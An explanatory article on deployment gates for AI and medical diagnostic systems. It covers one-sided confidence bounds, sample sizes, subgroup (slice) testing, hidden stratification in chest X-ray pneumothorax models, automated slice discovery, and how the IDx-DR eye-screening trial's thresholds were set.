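# Deployment gates that use confidence bounds and subgroup results instead of averages

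## What a deployment gate decides, and what an average leaves out

A deployment gate is a rule that an organisation sets before testing an AI system or device, and then uses to decide from the results whether to release the system, block it or gather more data. Medical device trials include such rules, as do the automated pipelines that companies use to release software. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, defines the gate formally as a function that takes the results of a set of test scenarios and returns "deploy", "block" or "manual", where "manual" means that a person reviews the case.

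The simplest deployment gate compares a system's average score with a required level. If the level is 85% and the system handles 90% of the test cases correctly, it passes. But the test cases are only a sample, and a different sample would have given a different score. The average can also be high even when the system fails a small group badly. A stricter gate therefore requires the score to exceed the level by a margin that allows for chance, separately for each group of people or conditions that matters. This requires more test data, causes longer delays and rejects some systems that were good enough.

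### Thresholds, slices and measures

The threshold is the level of performance that the developer must show the system reaches. Statistics cannot determine what that level should be. *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* leaves the choice to physicians and mentions 85% as a usual minimum for the lower end of the confidence interval. A slice is a part of the test data in which all cases share a feature of the person, input or setting, such as patients over 75 or images from one make of scanner. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) texts call it a "subgroup".

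Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a test that sorts people into ill and well. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 50 of them have the disease. A program that calls everyone healthy is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%, but it detects none of the 50 cases. Clinicians therefore report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 0 of 50. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 950 of 950. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* points out that two tests can have the same accuracy even when one is strong on sensitivity and the other on specificity.

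Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a scoring system's performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not determine how many cases the system will miss at the cut-off a hospital uses.

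*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) shows how the consequences of using a test can determine the accuracy it needs. Its example is a study by Jérémie Cohen and colleagues, who looked at rules that predict from symptoms whether a child's sore throat is caused by streptococcal bacteria. About 35 in 100 such children have the infection, and at least 60 in 100 were receiving antibiotics. Cohen's team wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. With a sensitivity of 85%, about 30 of the 35 infected children get the drug. That leaves 10 prescriptions for the 65 who do not need it, so the specificity must be about 85%. Other uses require different accuracy. Korevaar and colleagues think a triage test that misses one case in 1,000 may be worth having even with a specificity of 30%.

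### Chance and mixture

Suppose the threshold is 85% and a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. The 90% is a point estimate, which is the performance observed in the sample with no allowance for luck. A system whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would still score 90 or better in about one test out of ten, so the result does not rule out 85%. If the system gets 900 of 1,000 right, the point estimate is the same, but a true 85% system would almost never do so well. The lower confidence bound reflects this difference. It is 83.6% with 100 cases, so the system fails, and 88.3% with 1,000, so it passes.

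An average can also hide poor performance in a small subgroup, and a larger test does not fix this. Suppose a system is right on 96% of cases in a subgroup that makes up 95% of the data, and on 60% of cases in the remaining 5%. Its average is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%. With 10,000 test cases, the lower bound on that average is about 93.8%, far above an 85% threshold, even though people in the smaller subgroup get wrong answers 40% of the time. Detecting the problem requires a separate result for that subgroup, and therefore test data that identifies its members.

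Splitting the data into subgroups makes each estimate less certain because it rests on fewer cases. In a test of 1,000 cases, the 5% subgroup has only 50. If the system gets 45 of those right, the point estimate is 90%, but the lower confidence bound is 80.1%.

### The bound as a hypothesis test

A gate that uses a lower confidence bound presumes that the system falls short until the data show otherwise. Its null hypothesis is that true performance is at or below the threshold. The developer rejects this hypothesis by producing a result that would be rare if it were true, usually one with a probability of 5% or less. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the lowest true performance that the data fail to rule out by this standard, so a bound above the threshold rules out the threshold and everything below it. If the whole test were repeated many times, a valid bound would land above the true performance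 at most 5% of the time. This error rate describes the method and doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system performs above the threshold.

If a gate covers two measures, both must pass. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the usual form for diagnostic tests, in which sensitivity and specificity are each tested against their own minimum, and the overall null hypothesis is rejected only if both separate ones are. Cohen's team applied this kind of requirement to six ways of predicting strep throat, and none passed. One of them, Attia's rule, had both point estimates above 85%, so a gate based on averages would have accepted it, but its confidence limits extended below 85%. Cohen's team acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to show that the rule worked. Failing a gate means that the evidence was insufficient;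 the system may be poor, or its test may have been too small.

Setting the threshold before seeing the results matters as much as the arithmetic, because a team that has seen the results can nearly always find a threshold they meet. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have often skipped this step. Korevaar and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis of 126 published accuracy studies, in which 12% reported any statistical test related to their aims and no more than 11% justified their sample size.

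### The exact bound and the Wilson bound

The exact bound comes straight from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent trials that all have the same chance p of success. Any one sequence with k right answers and n − k wrong ones has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The probability of x or more right answers is the sum

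P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from x to n.

For 90 right answers out of 100, the sum is 9.9% at p = 0.85 and 5% at p = 0.836. The sum grows with p, so any smaller p puts it below 5%, which makes 83.6% the lower bound. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934, and software packages list it under their names. Statistical software can compute the bound directly as the 5% point of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, a formula given in Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*.

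"Exact" here means that the error rate never exceeds the stated 5%. The actual rate is often well below that, because the number of right answers must be a whole number. With 100 cases and an 85% threshold, a system needs 92 right answers to pass, and a system whose true accuracy is exactly 85% passes only 2.7% of tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need a strict guarantee. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, puts the extra width of the two-sided interval at roughly 1/n, or one percentage point at 100 cases, and notes that some regulators still insist on exact intervals. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, applies the exact one-sided 95% bound to the cases that an agent would handle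 without human review.

The Wilson bound replaces the binomial with a normal curve. It keeps every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the observed result, where the standard error is the one that p itself would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a one-sided 95% bound z is 1.645. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for its lower root gives

L = (x + z²/2 − z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²).

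The Wilson bound is 84.0% for 90 right out of 100 and 88.3% for 900 out of 1,000, close to the exact values. The two methods can still lead to different release decisions. With 91 right out of 100, the Wilson bound is 85.2% and the exact bound is 84.8%, so the system passes an 85% gate under Wilson but fails under the exact method. In this example, the Wilson gate passes a system with a true accuracy of 85% in 5.5% of tests, slightly above the intended 5%. The choice of method depends on whether 5% is a maximum or a target, but the organisation has to name the method before it sees the data.

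The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, calculates the standard error from the observed proportion, and it is a bad choice for a gate. Brown and colleagues computed its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. When the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% Wald interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. The interval also fails at a perfect score, where the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is 100%, whether the test had five cases or 5,000.

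All these formulas assume independent cases and a measure that counts successes. For an AUC, or for clusters of related test items, analysts often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data with replacement.

### What zero errors are worth

When a test finds no errors in n cases, the upper bound on the true error rate e can be worked out by hand. The probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The bound is the largest e for which this probability is at least 5%, which is e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms of (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. Since ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, the bound is close to 3/n.

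This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without complications. Above 30 cases, it agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point, according to *The First Positive* (2022). A chatbot that passes all 300 safety tests may still fail as often as once in 100 times.

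The formula also gives the minimum slice size for each threshold. Even if the system makes no errors, a slice needs at least 19 cases for the exact bound to exceed 85%, 59 to exceed 95%, and 299 to exceed 99%. A group with only 18 people in the test data therefore cannot pass an 85% gate.

### False passes and false blocks

A gate can err in two directions, as Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, observes: it can clear a bad model or reject a good one. A false pass is the release of a system whose true performance is below the threshold, and a false block stops a system that is good enough. Power is the probability that a system of a stated good quality gets through. For a test of 100 cases and a threshold of 85%, the binomial distribution gives these chances of release:

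| True accuracy | Gate on the average (85 or more right) | Gate on the exact lower bound (92 or more right) |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 85% | 57% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 96% | 32% |
| 95% | over 99% | 94% |

A gate on the average releases a system whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold about half the time, regardless of sample size, because the observed score is about as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. The gate on the lower bound nearly eliminates the false passes in the table, but it also stops a system with a true accuracy of 90% in two tests out of three. With 1,000 cases, the same system would pass almost every time.

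People still build gates that use plain percentages. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for applications built on language models. It has five measures with fixed thresholds, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%, which the paper presents as near-zero tolerance. If such a gate ran 100 safety tests, 95 passes would meet that threshold, but the exact lower confidence bound on the pass rate would be 89.8%.

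A false pass harms the people on whom an organisation uses the system. A false block takes up the developer's time, requires a larger test, and harms people who would have been better off with the new system than with what they have now. Industrial inspectors, who accept or reject whole lots of goods based on a sample, have older names for the two errors. The Mathematical Association of America explains them as the consumer's risk (accepting a bad lot) and the producer's risk (rejecting a good lot). These names fit medicine badly because either error can harm patients.

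The customary rates differ too. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for the producer's risk (a false block) and 10% for the consumer's risk (a false pass), and advises lowering the rate for the more serious mistake. Korevaar and colleagues reverse these rates in their sample-size example, with 5% for a false pass and 10% for a false block. Neither pair has special authority. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports a simulation on systems that look up documents before answering. A stricter gate reduced unsafe releases at every sample size tested, but caused more false alarms and lowered throughput.

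A gate can also return a third verdict, which is to collect more samples. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), written with banks in mind, sets two thresholds for each measure. The outer one marks the minimum viable level, and the inner one marks the level at which the bank may expand the use without extra controls. If the confidence interval straddles both, the bank collects more samples. This is sensible, but Pollanen warns that an ordinary bound loses its guarantee when a team checks it repeatedly as data accumulate. A team that keeps sampling until the bound clears will release bad systems more often than the nominal 5%. It has to fix the number of checks in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

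### How many cases one slice needs

The required sample size depends on the threshold p₀, on the true performance p₁ that the developer expects, and on the two error rates. In the normal approximation, the gate passes a slice when the observed proportion exceeds p₀ by 1.645 standard errors, each of size √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). Results for a system with true performance p₁ scatter around p₁ with standard error √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n), and 90% of them lie above a point 1.282 standard errors below p₁. For 90% power that point must reach the passing mark. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

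n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))².

*Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute NIST, derives its formula from the same approximation. With a threshold of 85% and an expected sensitivity of 92%, the formula gives 179 infected children, the same figure that Korevaar and colleagues obtain for the strep throat rules. Only 35% of children with a sore throat have the infection, so the study has to recruit about 511 children. A gate on specificity, with an expected value of 95%, needs only 76 uninfected children, and the same study would include several times that many.

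The sample size formula divides by the square of p₁ − p₀, so narrow margins require many more cases. If the true sensitivity were 88.5% instead of 92%, the number of infected children needed would rise from 179 to about 810. Planners sometimes use a shorter formula that omits the term for power. *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record* gives one, n = z²p₁(1 − p₁)/(p₁ − p₀)², which yields 41 cases for the same 85% and 92% with z at 1.645. A study of that size passes only if the observed result is at least as good as the expected one, which happens about half the time. These numbers are for a single slice. A gate that covers many slices needs enough cases for each, and every added slice is another chance of a false block.

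### Floors, gaps and regressions

So far the gate has been an absolute floor, which requires each slice to reach 85% regardless of how the other slices perform. Two other kinds of gate are comparative. A gap gate limits how far a slice may fall behind the rest, or behind the best-served slice. It passes when the upper confidence bound on the difference is below a stated margin. A no-regression gate uses the same test to limit how far a replacement may fall behind the present system. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* distinguishes it from a test against a preset minimum.

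Different kinds of gate can give different results for the same system. Suppose the present system is right 95% of the time in each of two slices, and its replacement is right 96% of the time in one and 88% in the other. Ignoring chance variation, the replacement clears an 85% floor in both slices. It fails a five-point gap limit, and it fails a no-regression gate for the second slice because people there would be worse off than before. Now suppose the present system scores 78% in both slices and the new one scores 80%. The new system passes the gap limit and the no-regression gate, but the 85% floor blocks it, even though keeping the old system leaves everyone slightly worse served.

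Comparing two scores also takes more data than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. With 179 cases in each of two slices and an observed score of 92% in both, the upper bound on the gap is still nearly five percentage points. A no-regression gate can recover some of the lost precision by running the old and new systems on the same cases, so that easy and hard cases affect both alike. A gate that compares slices made up of different people can't pair cases this way.

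## Chest X-rays: a good average that hid missed collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Severe untreated cases can end in respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse, according to the review *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found that an AI model detected pneumothorax much better in patients who already had a drain than in those without one.

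This is an example of hidden stratification, in which the test data contain an important subgroup on which the model does badly, but the labels do not identify that subgroup. A gate that requires a good result on every listed subgroup does not protect against this problem, because the subgroup is not listed.

### The chest drain result

The researchers used ChestX-ray14, a public dataset released in 2017 with 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels for 14 conditions come from radiologists' reports. The labels show whether a patient has a pneumothorax, but not whether the patient has a drain. The model was a DenseNet-121, a common type of image-recognition network, which John Zech had trained to reproduce the published system CheXNet.

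A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the test set for drains, and the team calculated the results separately for cases with and without them.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
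| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The last column uses a cut-off that raises a false alarm on half of the films without a pneumothorax. Even at that cut-off, the model missed 15 in 100 cases without a drain, compared with 1 in 100 with one. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

A detector could help only patients without a drain, because a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax. Missing a treated case does little harm, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who no longer needed a diagnosis. A gate that required an overall AUC of 0.85 would have passed this model.

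The published figures are not entirely consistent. If the team compared both groups with the same films of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should equal the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by their shares of cases, which is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper reports 0.87 and does not explain the difference. The gap between the groups is still statistically significant. A separate benchmark, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, also found that CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when the patients had no tube, and that its results improved notably as the share of patients with tubes rose.

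Hospital data will often include many patients with chest drains. Herak, Korpar and colleagues (2026), in *Pneumothorax*, studied 60 patients admitted to one hospital with a collapsed lung, and 73% of them received chest drainage. So a test set can match the hospital's patients and still be a poor guide to how well a model finds new cases.

### Fractures, joints and everyday photographs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for the same effect in three other datasets. In one, a model identified hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% for all 643 fractures, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Both subgroup sensitivities were statistically significantly lower than the overall figure. The subgroup AUCs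 did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a gate on AUC could have missed the problem.

These are good results by most standards, but the slices are small. A sensitivity of 90% on 38 fractures means the model found about 34 of them, which gives an exact lower bound of 77.5%. It found 74 of 81 cervical fractures, which gives a lower bound of 84.4%. Both slices would pass an 85% gate on the point estimate but fail it on the lower bound. The overall result would pass, with a lower bound of about 97%.

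The MURA dataset contains X-rays of bones and joints that radiologists marked only as normal or abnormal. The team trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for patients with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The authors do not think this failure matters much in practice, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Deciding which subgroups should be able to block a release therefore requires medical judgement.

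The last experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. Dolphins, for example, are a narrow class within marine mammals. The researchers trained a model to recognise only the broad classes, then checked its accuracy on each narrow one. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its broad class. To see how much of this was chance, they shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and repeated the calculation. The variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average, so most of it had come from real differences between the kinds of picture.

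### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link poor performance on a subgroup to four causes: too few examples, inaccurate labels, features that are hard to see, and spurious correlates. A spurious correlate often appears alongside a condition without being part of it, as a chest drain does with a pneumothorax. A model can learn to detect the correlate instead of the disease.

The evidence is strongest for the first two causes, because the team created them on purpose in CIFAR-100. When they removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the broad class that includes them fell only five points.

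In the medical data the causes are harder to separate. Degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three abnormalities the team examined in MURA, but it is subtle, and only 60% of cases were originally labeled "abnormal". Metal implants were the least common and had less accurate labels than fractures, yet the model detected them best, presumably because metal is so bright on an X-ray. The drain result may also have more than one cause. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and radiologists often miss them too, so some of the gap would probably remain even if the model did not rely on drains.

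A weak result for one subgroup may also reflect another subgroup that overlaps with it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for such overlaps in mammography. Architectural distortion, a pulled or puckered pattern in breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race and breast density were not significantly associated with missed cases. A developer who looked at each feature alone might have collected more data for the wrong group.

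### Three ways to find a hidden slice

Schema completion means listing the important kinds of case in advance and labelling them in the test set. It suits a deployment gate well because experts can agree on the list before anyone sees the results. It cannot catch a kind of case that the experts leave out, and new treatments can make the list out of date. It can also require an enormous amount of labelling. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give the example of a well-known skin cancer dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, whose creators reported results for only three broad ones. They point out that testing every category on enough cases could need more data than the training set contains.

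They propose testing only "subsets of concern", which are groups of cases where a model is likely to do badly and mistakes would be dangerous. The developer of a pneumothorax detector, for example, would have to report its results on patients without chest tubes. They suggest that radiologists' professional bodies list these subsets so that each developer doesn't have to. If the test set already has enough cases, the developer pays only for the extra labels. Otherwise the developer has to look for more of the rare cases, which is much cheaper than collecting patients at random. If only 20% of pneumothorax cases have no chest tube, a random collection would need about 895 pneumothorax cases to include the 179 without tubes that the 85% gate required in the strep throat example.

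In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the drain problem was found. This takes less work than labelling everything, and it can reveal a slice that nobody thought to list. But it depends on what the expert notices, and a person can review only a modest number of images, so small effects and rare groups are easy to miss. For example, an expert will probably not see a pattern in a dangerous disease that appears twice in the test set.

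Clustering automates part of the search. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort images into two to five groups based on the internal numbers the model computes just before its final answer. They compared groups with high and low error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease was the model's weakest area but made up similar shares of the high-error group (12%) and the low-error group (8%). Clustering can separate only images that the model's internal numbers already distinguish, and a person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

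### A commercial model that passed

Hidden stratification is not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. The test set had 2,557 studies from Australian radiology clinics and MIMIC-CXR, a US hospital dataset. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's other scans and reports.

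The researchers compared four slices with the full test set: patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, and not upright when the X-ray was taken. They did this for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. A comparison passed if the confidence interval for the difference in AUC, widened to allow for eight comparisons, stayed above −0.05. All eight passed. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain, the opposite of the pattern in ChestX-ray14. The largest drop was 0.013, in patients who were not upright, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.001.

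This is good evidence that a model can detect pneumothorax without relying on drains. The paper credits the detailed training labels, and notes that patient position was the only one of the four features the developers had not labelled for training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop equally well.

The margin of 0.05 is common in radiology research, but it is generous for a model this good. With an AUC of 0.981, the model ranks a patient with a pneumothorax below one without it in 1.9% of pairs. On a slice with an AUC of 0.931, it would get 6.9% of pairs wrong, more than three times as many, and the slice would still be at the margin. The study also compared each slice with a full test set that includes the slice, which makes differences look smaller, and it reported AUCs instead of the share of cases missed at the cut-off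 doctors use. The test set had 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain. If a gate had required the exact lower bound on sensitivity to be at least 85%, the model could have missed at most four of them.

Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it. No patient was in both the training and test sets, but both sets came from the same population, and the authors call for tests elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences. The study tested slices its authors could name, so it doesn't show how the product performs on slices nobody has thought of.

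Newer models can have larger gaps. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open vision-language models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of 432 pneumothoraces, so the exact upper bound on each model's sensitivity is 0.7%. Both also scored barely above chance overall, so a gate on the average would have stopped them anyway. But choosing between the two best models on the average would have meant picking the one that missed more collapsed lungs. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 70% against 62% for Lingshu, but it found only 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu found 67%. Lingshu did, however, raise more false alarms in a second dataset (25% against 5%).

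### Automatic subgroup discovery

Since 2020, researchers have developed more elaborate versions of the clustering approach. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called DOMINO. A separate image model, CLIP, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. DOMINO then groups images that have similar appearances and similar predictions from the classifier under test. The team always set DOMINO to produce 15 groups. They fitted the grouping on one set of patients, the validation set, and measured the classifier's accuracy on another, the test set.

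The researchers first tested DOMINO on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. They made both marks more common in patients with the disease, then treated the lines as a known feature and the tag as a hidden one. A comparison based on the lines alone missed the larger gap that the tag caused, but DOMINO found groups that reflected this gap without any information about either mark.

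DOMINO repeatedly found groups of real chest X-rays on which a classifier for enlarged hearts had less than 60% accuracy, while accuracy on most groups was about 90%. Splitting the same patients by recorded features such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. The test set had 22,281 images, or nearly 1,500 per group on average, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. In a skin lesion dataset, DOMINO found a group of 738 lesions with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant.

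The skin result is less alarming than it sounds. Almost all the errors must have been benign lesions that the classifier called malignant, because the group contained so few malignant ones. DOMINO uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups, so it can put many of the positive calls together. When cancer is very rare, most positive calls are wrong, so such a group will have low accuracy even if its lesions share no other feature that causes errors. However, the groups also corresponded to the colour and size of the lesions, which suggests that appearance contributed to the errors too.

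Other tests have produced mixed results. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained pneumothorax classifiers to make mistakes on patients with tubes and other support devices, then checked whether slice discovery could find those patients. When the method used images alone, 57% of the ten images most typical of the discovered slice belonged to the planted group. Adding information such as the camera view raised this to 64%, a modest gain over the 47% among all misclassified images. The method did worse when the planted problem was inaccurate labels, and half of the versions tested were then no better than looking at all the errors together.

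A discovered group also needs a description before anyone can act on it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque". In the chest X-ray data, Bissoto's groups did not match age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital would not know which patients to protect.

### Why a discovered slice needs fresh data

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on every kind of patient, and an analyst divides 750 test cases at random into 15 groups of 50. In about six tests out of ten, at least one group will score 82% or lower by chance. If the analyst reports only that group, the system will appear to have a weakness it does not have. In a real search, the analyst tries many more groupings and deliberately looks for low scores.

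In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) of the company AZmed measured how much of the variation in AUC between groups of X-rays could be due to chance. They grouped X-rays by their patterns of fine and coarse detail and calculated how much the AUC varied between groups. They then repeated the calculation with random groups of the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients. The AUC consistently varied more between the real groups, but at most about twice as much as between the random ones.

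Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, where researchers search the results for patients who respond unusually to a drug. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, call it the winner's curse. The chosen group stands out partly by luck, and an ordinary confidence interval for it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level. According to *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), the search also distorts the estimate for everyone outside the group. If a developer removes the subgroup with the worst result from a product's intended use, the result for the remaining patients will therefore look slightly too good.

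León and Anderson's correction needs no new patients. It repeats the selection on many randomly perturbed versions of the data, measures how much the selection exaggerates the result on average, and subtracts that amount. The guarantee applies to a fixed list of candidate groups, but a clustering method creates new groups each time it runs.

People can also misread what a search finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers tested each description on a new sample of matching images and counted it as correct if accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that kind of object. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for slices from DOMINO, 49% for slices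 from PlaneSpot, a rival method, and 35% for a random selection of errors.

A description that fitted most of the pictures in a slice was no more likely to be correct than other descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the failures from a group that the model mostly gets right. For example, a slice might contain ten photographs of snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out a hundred that it recognised. Someone who saw only the slice would conclude that the model fails on stop signs in snow.

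Fresh data solve both problems, because nobody used them to choose the slice. The developer writes down a rule for which patients belong to the slice, collects new cases that fit, and computes the lower confidence bound on those cases alone. When testing several slices, the developer also has to adjust the bounds for the number of slices. A developer who retrains the model to fix a weak slice also needs new cases to show that the repair worked.

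The rule should not depend on the model's output. A radiologist can check any X-ray for a chest drain, whichever model is under test. DOMINO assigns patients to groups based partly on the classifier's predictions, so updating the classifier may move a patient to a different group, and the old and new results would no longer describe the same patients.

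## The IDx-DR eye-screening trial: which number the lower bound had to clear

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that checks retinal photographs taken by staff at a primary-care practice for signs of the disease. In April 2018 it became the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

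*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that the authorisation relied on. The lower confidence bounds had to clear 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. A reader could easily mistake the endpoints in the abstract for these thresholds, because it compares a sensitivity of 87.2% with an endpoint of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7% with an endpoint of 82.5%.

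### How the trial worked

Between January and July 2017, ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course, then photographed each patient's retinas. The software reported whether it had detected disease, or that the pictures were too poor to use. "Disease" meant retinopathy worse than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

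Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because the readers could see parts of the retina that the software could not. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect for a successor that uses a handheld camera. Its sensitivity was 97.3% when the Wisconsin readers graded the same pictures as the software, but 79.6% when they had the wider pictures and scans.

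IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, and two of the paper's authors owned shares in the company. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to the results until the database was final. Nobody analysed the data early, so the developer could not stop the trial when the results happened to look good.

Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, 40 had no grading from the reading centre and another 33 had no usable result from the software. That left 819 patients, 198 with disease and 621 without. IDx-DR detected disease in 173 of the 198, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621, a specificity of 89.5%.

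### Null values, minimums and expected performance

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | 75% | 77.5% |
| Minimum for the population | 80% | 80% |
| Alternative hypothesis (the published "endpoint") | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed result | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Lower confidence bound | 81.1% | 86.5% |

The null hypothesis is the performance level the lower bound has to rule out, and the alternative hypothesis is the performance the planners assume when calculating how many patients they need. In the trial's statistical plan, 85% and 82.5% are the alternatives. But the results table lists them as "superiority endpoints", and the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, calls them "performance thresholds". *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study of a smartphone-based system, describes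 the same two figures as FDA-mandated cut-offs.

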